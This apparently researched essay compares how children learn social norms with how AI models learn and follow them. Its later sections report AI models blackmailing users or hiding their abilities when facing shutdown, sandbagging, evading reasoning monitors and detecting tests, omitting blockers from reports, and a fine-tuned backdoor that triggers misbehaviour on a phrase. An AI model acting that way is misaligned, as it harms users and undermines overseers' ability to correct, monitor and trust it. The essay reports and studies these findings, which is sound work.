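Researchers disagree about what enables children to learn social norms, and whether AI can learn them the same way depends partly on the answer. Children may be born with some moral knowledge, they may be good at inferring rules from a few examples, or they may have social drives that make other people's feelings and approval matter to them. More than one of these can be true, since a child has to both work out what the norms are and care about them.

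### How little instruction children need

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) showed invented games to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In a game called daxing, an adult pushed a block across a board with a wooden bat until it fell into a gutter. She also tipped the board so the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max said that he would dax too, and tipped the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good without naming a game, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

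Three-year-olds often told Max he was doing it wrong ("It does not go like this!"), and did so more when tipping was a mistake than when it wasn't. Two-year-olds showed this difference only when the researchers also counted plain orders such as "Take the stick!"

Children in the control condition had learned no rule, so they had nothing to enforce. So in a further study, 24 other three-year-olds learned a game before every test. A player could put a block into a hole in a wall only after a two-coloured block, used as a die, landed blue side up. Max then started building with the blocks. The children protested far more when he had said he was joining the game than when he had said he would rather build, so they understood that the rule applied only to players.

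In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) did not teach the children anything. Each of the two experiments had 48 three-year-olds, with four trials per child. The children saw an adult do something pointless once, such as pulling a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. A puppet then moved the bark in a slightly different way. In the second experiment, the objects were plainly rubbish, which the adult took out of a trash bag with a laugh.

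| How the adult acted | Trials with protest, objects from her own bag | Trials with protest, objects from the trash |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, while addressing the child | 39% | 23% |
| On purpose, while ignoring the child | 28% | 20% |
| By accident | 9% | 5% |

The children rarely protested when the adult's action had been an accident, so they weren't just objecting to anything new. But they let most of the puppet's actions pass, even though the researchers had excluded children who never corrected or helped the puppet during the warm-up. Schmidt and colleagues think some were too shy to intervene. They also counted remarks such as "He does it differently!" as protest, though such remarks don't state a rule.

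The children in these experiments seem to have a prior that deliberate but pointless actions show how something is done. It misled them here because there was no norm to learn. The same prior would help them learn real customs quickly, since many customs also look pointless to a newcomer.

Critics doubt that such experiments are about social norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are different in kind from social norms. For example, someone who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but someone who interrupts is still having a conversation. According to the same paper, the norms in children's everyday play are flexible and negotiable, and children start to acquire them in the first year by taking part. *Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) also questions how much a child's protest can tell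 us about early understanding of norms.

Following a norm often requires a child to give something up, which protesting does not. In *I Should but I Won't* (2013), Smith, Blake and Harris asked children aged three to eight how they should divide stickers with another child. Even the youngest knew the norm and said they should share equally, but children did not reliably follow it with real stickers until some years later. The younger children kept more for themselves, as they had predicted they would.

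Outside the laboratory, explicit lessons in how to behave are uncommon. In *The Anthropology of Childhood*, the anthropologist David Lancy uses ethnographies from around the world to show that adults in most societies seldom set out to teach children, who learn mostly by watching, joining in and following older children. Other anthropologists find teaching more widely, partly because they count brief demonstrations and corrections. Hewlett and Roulette (2016) recorded such teaching between adults and infants among the Aka, a foraging people of central Africa. Consistent with Lancy's account, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that recorded conversations between parents and young children contain little explicit instruction about moral rules, and that most of it amounts to "no!" or "don't!"

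Children who get little instruction still get a lot of data. At 12 waking hours a day, a three-year-old has had about 13,000 hours to watch people and see how they react. A child who learns a rule from one demonstration in a laboratory brings all of that experience to it.

### Are infants born with moral preferences?

If infants judge others before they have had much chance to learn how, this suggests that some moral content is innate. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported such judgements in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the infants both characters, and all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

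Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin. Only 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run studies together, made the largest attempt. For *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an object with no face or goal, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. The researchers conclude that the preference for helpers in the hill scenario is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or doesn't exist.

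In other scenarios, infants may still prefer characters who treat others well. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers up to 32 months old. Overall, 64% preferred characters who helped, comforted or acted fairly (95% confidence interval: 61% to 68%). The analysis found no sign that researchers had held back negative results, but larger studies found smaller effects, and results differed between live shows and films.

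If the true share of infants choosing the helper were 64% in every scenario, a study of 32 infants would still find 16 or fewer choosing the helper about 7% of the time, so Schlingloff's result could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the ManyBabies result, because its social condition had about 300 infants and the probability of a share below 50% would be less than one in a million. Either the 64% average is too high, or the true share differs between scenarios or methods.

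In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants a scene over a video call in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. The infants looked more at the helper. But when a character acted consistently four times and then broke the pattern once, the evidence for a preference was mixed, and there was none when the inconsistent act came first. Since people are rarely consistent, a preference this fragile could give an infant only limited guidance about whom to trust.

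Even a robust preference for helpers would explain only a small part of how children learn norms. It could be an early form of caring about how people treat one another, but a child couldn't work out from it when to whisper, whose turn it is or what counts as stealing.

### Working out what a rule covers

Children draw finer moral distinctions than anyone teaches them. Most people, for example, take "don't steal" to forbid stealing but not to require them to prevent every theft. Some philosophers and psychologists have inferred from such distinctions that people have an innate moral grammar, like the innate grammar Noam Chomsky proposed for language. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational rules*, argues that children can learn these distinctions with the same statistical reasoning they use to learn other things.

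His main tool is the size principle: if two rules both fit the examples, the one that covers fewer acts becomes more probable with every further example. Suppose a child has seen three people get into trouble for dropping litter. The narrow rule forbids dropping litter. The wide rule forbids letting litter lie, so it also covers walking past someone else's. Say the narrow rule covers *N* kinds of act and the wide rule covers four times as many. If the examples are a random sample of violations, each has a probability of 1/N under the narrow rule and 1/(4N) under the wide one. For three examples:

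(1/N)³ ÷ (1/(4N))³ = 4³ = 64

The three violations favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the child multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave the rules beforehand. A child who initially thought the wide rule ten times as likely would then favour the narrow one by 6.4 to 1. The child can infer that walking past litter is allowed without being told, because if the wide rule were in force, it would be a strange coincidence that all three offenders had dropped the litter themselves.

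One violation gives odds of only 4 to 1 in this example, yet people often settle on the narrow rule after a single case. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggest that people do this because most rules they have met forbid doing something, so they expect a new rule to do the same. This expectation is a learned prior, but it works like the innate bias that defenders of a moral grammar propose.

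The figure of 64 depends on how the examples arise. If a parent comments on whatever the child happens to do, and the child often drops things but is seldom near other people's litter, three scoldings for dropping would be expected under either rule and so would favour neither. To apply the size principle correctly, a child has to know something about why these examples came up and not others.

Partington and colleagues tested whether people reason this way about whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island, usually with two invented groups, where about a third of each group wore a ribbon. A video labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule. The adults then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The second column of the table shows the result of applying the size principle to the four examples.

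| Share of islanders in the group the examples came from | Odds in favour of a rule for that group only | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 48% |

The adults moved in the direction the formula predicts, but not nearly as far. With odds of 625 to 1, hardly anyone who began with an open mind should have applied the rule to both groups. Partington and colleagues think people may lean towards rules that apply to everyone. In a version with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took account of the groups' sizes, while five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everyone regardless. So this kind of reasoning probably doesn't explain how three-year-olds learn norms so quickly, at least where groups are concerned.

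Joshua May, a philosopher who admires the book, raises further difficulties in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). People often wrong each other by omission, through unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Parents also rarely spell out exceptions, so a child may learn that white lies are acceptable by noticing that nobody is punished for them and that being told one doesn't hurt much. Some moral change looks nothing like counting violations. May's example is Americans who came to accept gay people after a friend or relative came out, because they couldn't respect one same-sex relationship and reject all the others.

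Nichols's theory mainly explains how children come to know norms. An anthropologist could use the size principle to work out a village's marriage rules without feeling bound by them. According to May, Nichols considers emotions essential to normal moral thinking but doesn't think natural emotions can explain why people are motivated to be moral.

### What makes a child care

Byrnes tries to explain that motivation much as he explains the fear of spiders. In his account, crude innate circuits in the brain's steering subsystem provide the rewards, and learning determines what triggers them. He describes a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and develops it in later essays.

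Innate circuits respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. The brain learns from these responses to recognise when it is thinking about a person, even one who isn't there. When a child thinks about someone in pain, the predictors trained by the child's own pain briefly activate. The steering subsystem then has two signals, one for pain and one indicating that the thought is about someone else. If the other person is a friend, it responds with displeasure, then with pleasure if the friend feels better. If the other person is an enemy, the response may be reversed.

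Byrnes thinks a related circuit rewards children when people they like or admire seem pleased with them. The brain learns to predict this reward, so just imagining such a person's approval becomes pleasant. A child may then feel proud of telling the truth even when nobody would have caught a lie, or ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered.

These drives don't specify particular norms. They would make a child want to do what the people they grow up among admire, whether that is being honest or taking revenge. They could also help children learn what the norms are, since a child who wants approval has a reason to notice what earns it. But they don't explain how a child generalises from one frown to a rule, which still requires something like Nichols's statistical reasoning.

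Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about the brain. Researchers have found circuits for some social behaviour in the hypothalamus of mice, but nobody has identified in humans the circuits that Byrnes describes. The best evidence is indirect and comes from children who seem to lack such drives and from children who had almost no upbringing.

### Drives and upbringing

Psychologists say that a child has callous-unemotional traits if the child shows little guilt, little concern for other people's feelings and shallow emotions. Children with strong traits of this kind are at higher risk of psychopathy as adults. To see how much genes contribute, researchers compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If *r* is the correlation between twins, a simple estimate is:

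heritability ≈ 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

Viding and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds*, applied a related method for extreme scores to teachers' ratings of 3,687 twin pairs in England and Wales. They attributed about 67% of the difference between highly callous children and the rest to genes, and found no effect of the environment that twins share, such as their parents' income or general style of parenting. Among children with serious behaviour problems, the genetic share was 81% for those who were also callous and 30% for those who weren't.

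These figures fit Byrnes's view that some children have weaker social drives from birth, but the twin method can't identify what the genes affect. They might reduce a child's fear of punishment, for example. The method also doesn't show that parents have no influence, because it counts a parent's different treatment of two twins as unshared environment. Waller and colleagues (2018) compared 227 pairs of identical twins and found that the twin who received harsher and less affectionate treatment tended to be more callous. Genes can't explain the difference, since the twins had the same genes, though a callous child may also provoke harsher treatment. Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 adoptive families and found that antisocial behaviour in birth mothers predicted callous behaviour in toddlers they had not raised, and that praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother weakened the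 link.

Callous children also grow up in ordinary homes. Wootton and colleagues (1997) studied 166 children aged 6 to 13. Among children with few callous traits, those with inconsistent or harsh parents behaved much worse than those with competent parents, but highly callous children behaved poorly whatever the parenting. Later studies have not always found such a clear difference, but the pattern suggests that the discipline that works for most children depends on something callous children have less of.

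Psychopaths don't seem to lack moral knowledge. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. An influential earlier study had found that psychopaths couldn't distinguish moral rules from conventions. Aharoni and colleagues (2012) retested this by asking 109 prisoners to sort acts into the two kinds, and overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some components of psychopathy were associated with worse performance, so psychopaths' moral knowledge may not be entirely intact.

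In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and boys with autism. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking but cared less about hurting them. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking but cared about their feelings as much as other boys did. Both results would be hard to explain if one general ability to learn norms produced both knowledge of what others think and concern for how they feel.

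Twin and adoption studies mostly cover homes where somebody feeds, talks to and comforts the child. Romania's state orphanages just before and after 1989 often provided little more than food and shelter, and sometimes too little of both. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed 165 children whom British families had adopted from Romania, most of them from such institutions. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution turned out much like children adopted within Britain, but those who had spent longer had higher rates of lasting problems into adulthood, including inattention, autistic-like difficulties and a tendency to approach strangers without the usual reserve. About a fifth of this latter group had no such problems at any age.

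Children adopted early may have differed from those adopted late. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning 136 children in institutions to foster care or the usual care. Humphreys and colleagues (2015) assessed callous traits when the children were about 12. Those who had lived in institutions scored higher than children who never had, and foster care reduced the traits in boys but not in girls.

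These findings are compatible with the twin studies. If the drives need some responsive care to develop, and nearly every ordinary home provides enough, then a lack of such care will matter much more than differences among ordinary homes. But the orphanages also deprived children of conversation, play and sometimes food. This may have impaired their ability to learn norms as well as their concern for other people, and nobody can run the experiment that would separate these effects.

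It is also disputed whether a wish for approval is innate. Babies might learn to value smiles because the people who smile at them also feed and comfort them. Byrnes could reply that callous children in ordinary homes are fed and comforted too, yet care less about approval. Food and comfort therefore aren't enough for every child, but an unusually weak response to comfort or punishment could explain why these children care less, and that explanation needs no special drive for approval.

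## How well do machines learn human norms, and do they then follow them?

Frontier language models predict what Americans consider appropriate in everyday situations better than most Americans do. They are much less accurate about how norms differ between countries, and in simulated tasks they often break norms that they would follow if somebody mentioned them. Training on a few thousand examples can also broadly improve or worsen a model's behavior.

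### Predicting what Americans consider appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours, such as crying, flirting and whistling, with 15 situations, such as a church, a bus and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In existing data, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers treated each scenario's average rating as the norm.

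They then asked language models to imagine that a number of Americans had rated each scenario, and to give only their estimate of the average rating, to two decimal places. The prompt explained that "writing on a bus", for example, meant writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged its answers. They compared how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were from the average human rating.

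| Model | Average error in points | People it beat, using decimals | People it beat, using whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The people could answer only in whole numbers, so the last column is the fairer comparison. GPT-4.5 beat all 555 people when it used decimals and 553 of them when the researchers rounded its estimates. GPT-5 was further from the exact averages but slightly better at telling which scenarios people approve of more. Its estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the averages, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5.

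The models still made some large errors. This table shows how far their estimates were above or below the human average in five of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 misjudged most.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
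| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

All four models overrated how acceptable it is to kiss at the movies and underrated how acceptable it is to mumble there. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and novels make kissing in cinemas look more acceptable than it is, and that the models failed to account for mumbling being the politest way to talk during a film. GPT-5 overrated the acceptability of reading in church, while the other three models underrated it, perhaps because they treated it as reading a novel while the human raters thought of hymns and scripture.

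Only GPT-4.5 made a serious error in rating waving in one's own room. The other models' ratings came within about a point of the human average, so this mistake doesn't show a limit on what a model can learn from text. But across all 555 scenarios, when one model rated something too high or too low, the others tended to do the same.

### When people estimate the average too

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is flawed, because the models estimated the average rating while the people gave their own. Suppose half of a group rates whistling on a bus 3 and the other half rates it 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, while every person is off by two points, even if they all know that opinion is evenly divided.

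In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) thinks the comparison favoured people, because what people typically say defines the right answer. He is right that the standard is a human one, but the method still penalises each person for opinions that differ from the typical one. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what their society thinks, and only partly expressing a personal preference. This reduces the penalty for personal opinions but does not remove it.

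The same team removed it in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026). This time 320 people and six models estimated the American norms. The models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme ratings, as if every act had to be right or wrong, although the researchers had asked for a population average.

People's errors differed from one person to the next, so averaging their estimates greatly improved accuracy. Averaging the models' estimates helped little, because the models made similar mistakes. Combining estimates from people and models worked best.

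The advantage of independent errors is easy to calculate. If *n* estimators make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ, the typical error of their average is this fraction of a single estimator's:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the 2025 study, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged 0.49. Averaging all four models would therefore leave about 79% of a single model's typical error, and averaging an unlimited number of similar models would still leave 70%. If people's errors were independent, averaging four people's judgments would leave 50% of one person's typical error, and averaging a hundred would leave 10%. A person who misjudges a norm can often ask friends who judge it correctly, but everyone who consults the same model is likely to get the same wrong answer.

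### Norms in other countries

Both studies concern the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) repeated the exercise for 90 societies with GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than 25,000 people in those societies had rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5.

Within a single society, the models' estimates matched the ratings well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. But a model can score well on this measure by reproducing norms that hold nearly everywhere, such as that people may laugh at a party but not at a funeral. To test whether the models captured cultural differences, the researchers compared the estimates with the ratings across societies, one scenario at a time. The average correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33. The differences between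 societies were also less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey.

The models did best on kissing and flirting. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking and 0.11 for reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when some of them find the behaviour vulgar. Few people would write about how acceptable it is to read a newspaper in a particular place.

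Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth model's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. Those answers were not especially close to what Americans had actually said, so the models were defaulting to their own estimates of American answers.

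On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was closer to the average rating than 46% of individual respondents, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models, was closer than 82%. Results varied by society, with the models beating nearly all respondents in some and almost none in others. The models did much worse than in the American study, even though they had the same advantage in both: respondents gave their own ratings rather than estimates of the average.

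The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. For 26 societies with surveys about twenty years apart, the researchers asked the models to estimate both past and present ratings. Three of the models got the direction of change right in 46% to 52% of scenarios, while guessing that every norm had become more relaxed would have been right in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%.

About 70% of the survey respondents were students, and the samples did not represent whole populations. But GPT-5 did hardly any better when the researchers asked it specifically about students and compared its answers with students' ratings.

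Other studies have found similar errors. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others. In *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know* (Weng, Alzughbi et al., 2025), GPT-4o, an older model, detected only 36% of the norm violations in short exchanges between people from different countries. It missed every violation between an Indian and a Mexican, though the test had only eight basic conversations.

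### Physical scenes and other people's reactions

A written scenario states which behaviour to judge, but in a real scene the model has to identify what matters. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 questions about short videos filmed from one person's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so helping conflicts with staying on safe ground. The model had to pick the best of five actions and the best justification for it.

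The best model got both right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The test was unusually hard for models because the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the video. Human validators had also confirmed every answer, which favoured people. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may be much smaller now.

Knowing a norm also includes knowing what happens when somebody breaks it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 everyday violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear, in a dataset called NormReact. They asked 871 raters and six models from 2025 how the people around the violator would react and how they should react.

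The raters expected the reaction to depend on closeness. For family and close friends, they chose direct confrontation in 35% of answers and doing nothing in 22%. For strangers, they chose confrontation in 8% and doing nothing in 60%. The models predicted more gossip and more confrontation than the raters did. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers *should* do, the models' answers shifted from gossip towards verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models were least accurate about strangers, although the three commercial models did predict that strangers would do nothing more often than friends would.

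Rai and colleagues suspect that models' training text contains too much moral outrage and too little everyday tolerance, and that fine-tuning may reward firm condemnation. People also tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so real strangers may be more tolerant than even the raters expected. Someone who asks a model how colleagues will take an embarrassing mistake could therefore end up more worried than necessary.

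### Do norms require a body or a childhood?

The American results are good evidence that a system trained on text can learn to predict what people will call appropriate in situations it has never experienced, such as riding a bus. This contradicts a strong version of some theories of the mind, which hold that people understand social situations through their own bodily experience of them. The strong version implies that such a system could not learn what is appropriate on a bus.

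But the people who wrote the training text had bodies and childhoods. A model can learn about embarrassment from millions of people who have felt it. The results therefore show that a learner can get much of this knowledge second-hand, but not that the knowledge could have arisen without anybody's experience.

Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' success to "statistical learning over linguistic data alone", which is a slight overstatement. Companies also fine-tune their chat models on people's judgements of good and bad answers, which resembles the correction a child gets from adults. Measuring how much this fine-tuning contributed would require a comparison with models that had none.

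We also can't infer much from the results about how efficiently machines learn norms. A three-year-old can learn the rules of a new game from one demonstration, but has already spent about 13,000 waking hours among people. The models had processed tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears growing up. To compare children with models, researchers would have to invent a norm that appears in no training text and count how many examples each needed to learn it.

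The cross-cultural errors suggest a limit to second-hand knowledge, since the models did worst on ordinary behaviour that people seldom write about. Someone who had lived in both Algiers and Riyadh might know the differences that the models missed. Eriksson and colleagues didn't test such people, so we don't know whether living in both cities would be enough to learn them.

### Knowing a norm and following it

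A model that predicts ratings well may not act on them. Häggström warns against confusing knowing a norm with following it, and points out that people often know a norm and break it anyway. In experiments where models faced modification or shutdown, some also hid their abilities or blackmailed a user, and he has little doubt that they knew this violated social norms.

He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who draws a comparison with the civil-service examinations of imperial China. Candidates had to write convincing essays about Confucian ethics, so the examinations selected people who knew what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they lived by it. Written tests of norms have the same weakness when models take them. A model that meant to deceive people would also need to know their norms well, so a model that scores better on such tests may behave better or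 worse.

A more direct test is to give a model a task and see whether it follows a norm that nobody has mentioned. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with 550 simulated scenes in which a model could reach an ordinary goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way, such as crossing a road at the crosswalk or elsewhere. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received a first-person picture and a goal, then planned a series of actions.

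The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A broad hint, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. On tasks that involved returning shared objects or washing used dishes, the models never followed the norm unprompted.

Much of this noncompliance came from overlooking relevant details. When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a written description of the relevant objects and their locations, without stating any norm, its compliance rose from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it five general norms from a large database raised compliance only to 24.5%. The model had apparently learned the norms already but failed to detect that they applied.

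That doesn't explain everything, because the three models still broke the rule in more than a third of trials after Zhao and colleagues had told them exactly what it was. As the hints became more explicit, failures in which a model gave up either the norm or the goal for the sake of the other rose from 6.8% of trials to 21.9%. Children show a similar gap when they say they should share stickers equally and then keep more for themselves. But the cause may be different, because a model can fail to plan for two requirements at once without wanting anything for itself.

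### Evidence from current models

AI companies test how models behave in more realistic settings, and some of that behaviour is improving. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that, when browsing or doing office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised purchases or losing data.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its next models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessors. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Most employees know that they should mention this, and a model could surely state that norm if asked. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made these omissions much less common, just as spelling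 out what to do improved models' behavior in NormAct.

Tests of conduct are also harder to interpret when a model may detect that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than earlier models did. In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well partly because it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

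The most serious question is whether a model might cause a catastrophe by acting against its makers' intentions. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). Anthropic later judged the risk from its models to be low as of July 2026.

METR examined the later judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also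 thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

METR's review therefore gives some reassurance about what July's models could do, but little about how they would behave if they were more capable. METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low would be weaker for a model that learned new skills faster, unless that model also behaved better.

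### How little training it takes to change conduct

Fine-tuning can change a model's conduct with surprisingly few examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. It sometimes said that AI should enslave people or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions, a smaller share of the model's answers were misaligned.

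In another version, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but training on it did not make the model broadly misaligned. The difference seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The researchers also trained a model that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so anyone who tested it without that phrase would have found little wrong.

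According to the size principle, which Nichols applies to moral learning, a child who sees enough examples of the same kind should settle on the narrowest rule that fits them. But the examples favor the narrow rule only if a wider one would have produced other kinds of example. Here every user asked for code, so a malicious assistant and one that merely wrote insecure programs would have given the same 6,000 answers. The training data therefore couldn't favor the narrow rule about code, and which rule the model adopted depended on what it had learned before.

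*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified patterns of activity inside GPT-4o associated with morally questionable characters in its training text. Strengthening the main pattern made the model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

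This suggests why fine-tuning needs so few examples. If pretraining has already taught a model to imitate a thousand kinds of character, choosing one of them takes only about ten bits of information, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. Learning to imitate any of them from scratch would take far more. The real number of characters is unknown, and they surely blend into one another, but fine-tuning can be efficient for the same reason that someone who already knows most of a game's rules can learn the rest quickly.

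Written principles can also improve conduct. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught OpenAI's o3 to consult a short set of principles against deception before acting. In tests that differed from its training, the share of cases in which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

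Developers can also intervene earlier, by changing the text about AI in the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered a measure of misalignment from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later fine-tuning weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. The models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in a frontier model.

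These last results, and the few hundred examples that repaired GPT-4o, suggest that AI can learn good conduct from a modest amount of instruction. But insecure code taught malice quickly too. Sample efficiency is how fast a learner moves towards whatever its examples and rewards favour, good or bad. A model that could learn honesty from a hundredth as many examples might also learn malice from 60 pieces of insecure code instead of 6,000, and its developers would have a much harder time finding those 60 in the training data.

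## Does the upbringing of children show how hard it is to align AI?

Most children grow up reasonably kind after modest and inconsistent guidance, but we can infer little from this about how hard it will be to align AI. Parents teach a brain that already has social drives, and an AI's response to teaching likewise depends on what it starts with. Language models learn from text by people who had those drives, and they often react much as people would. A system that learned mainly by reinforcement learning would have no such source of humanlike reactions unless its designers supplied one.

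### The case for optimism

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their comparison with parents. Parents can't observe or edit a child's brain. They can only set an example, hand out rewards and punishments, and hope the child learns the right lesson. Some children rebel by doing the opposite of what they are told. Yet most people adopt the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well.

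Developers have much more precise tools than parents do. They can inspect every weight in a network and calculate how to change each one to make a desired behaviour more likely. They choose everything the model receives, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly. If parents' crude methods work so well on children, these better ones should work on AI.

Pope has also pointed out that research on controlling AI has a higher financial return than research on controlling people, because an AI can be copied. Nobody would spend $50 million to make one person perfectly controllable, but a company could spend that on an AI and make ten million copies, at a cost of $5 each.

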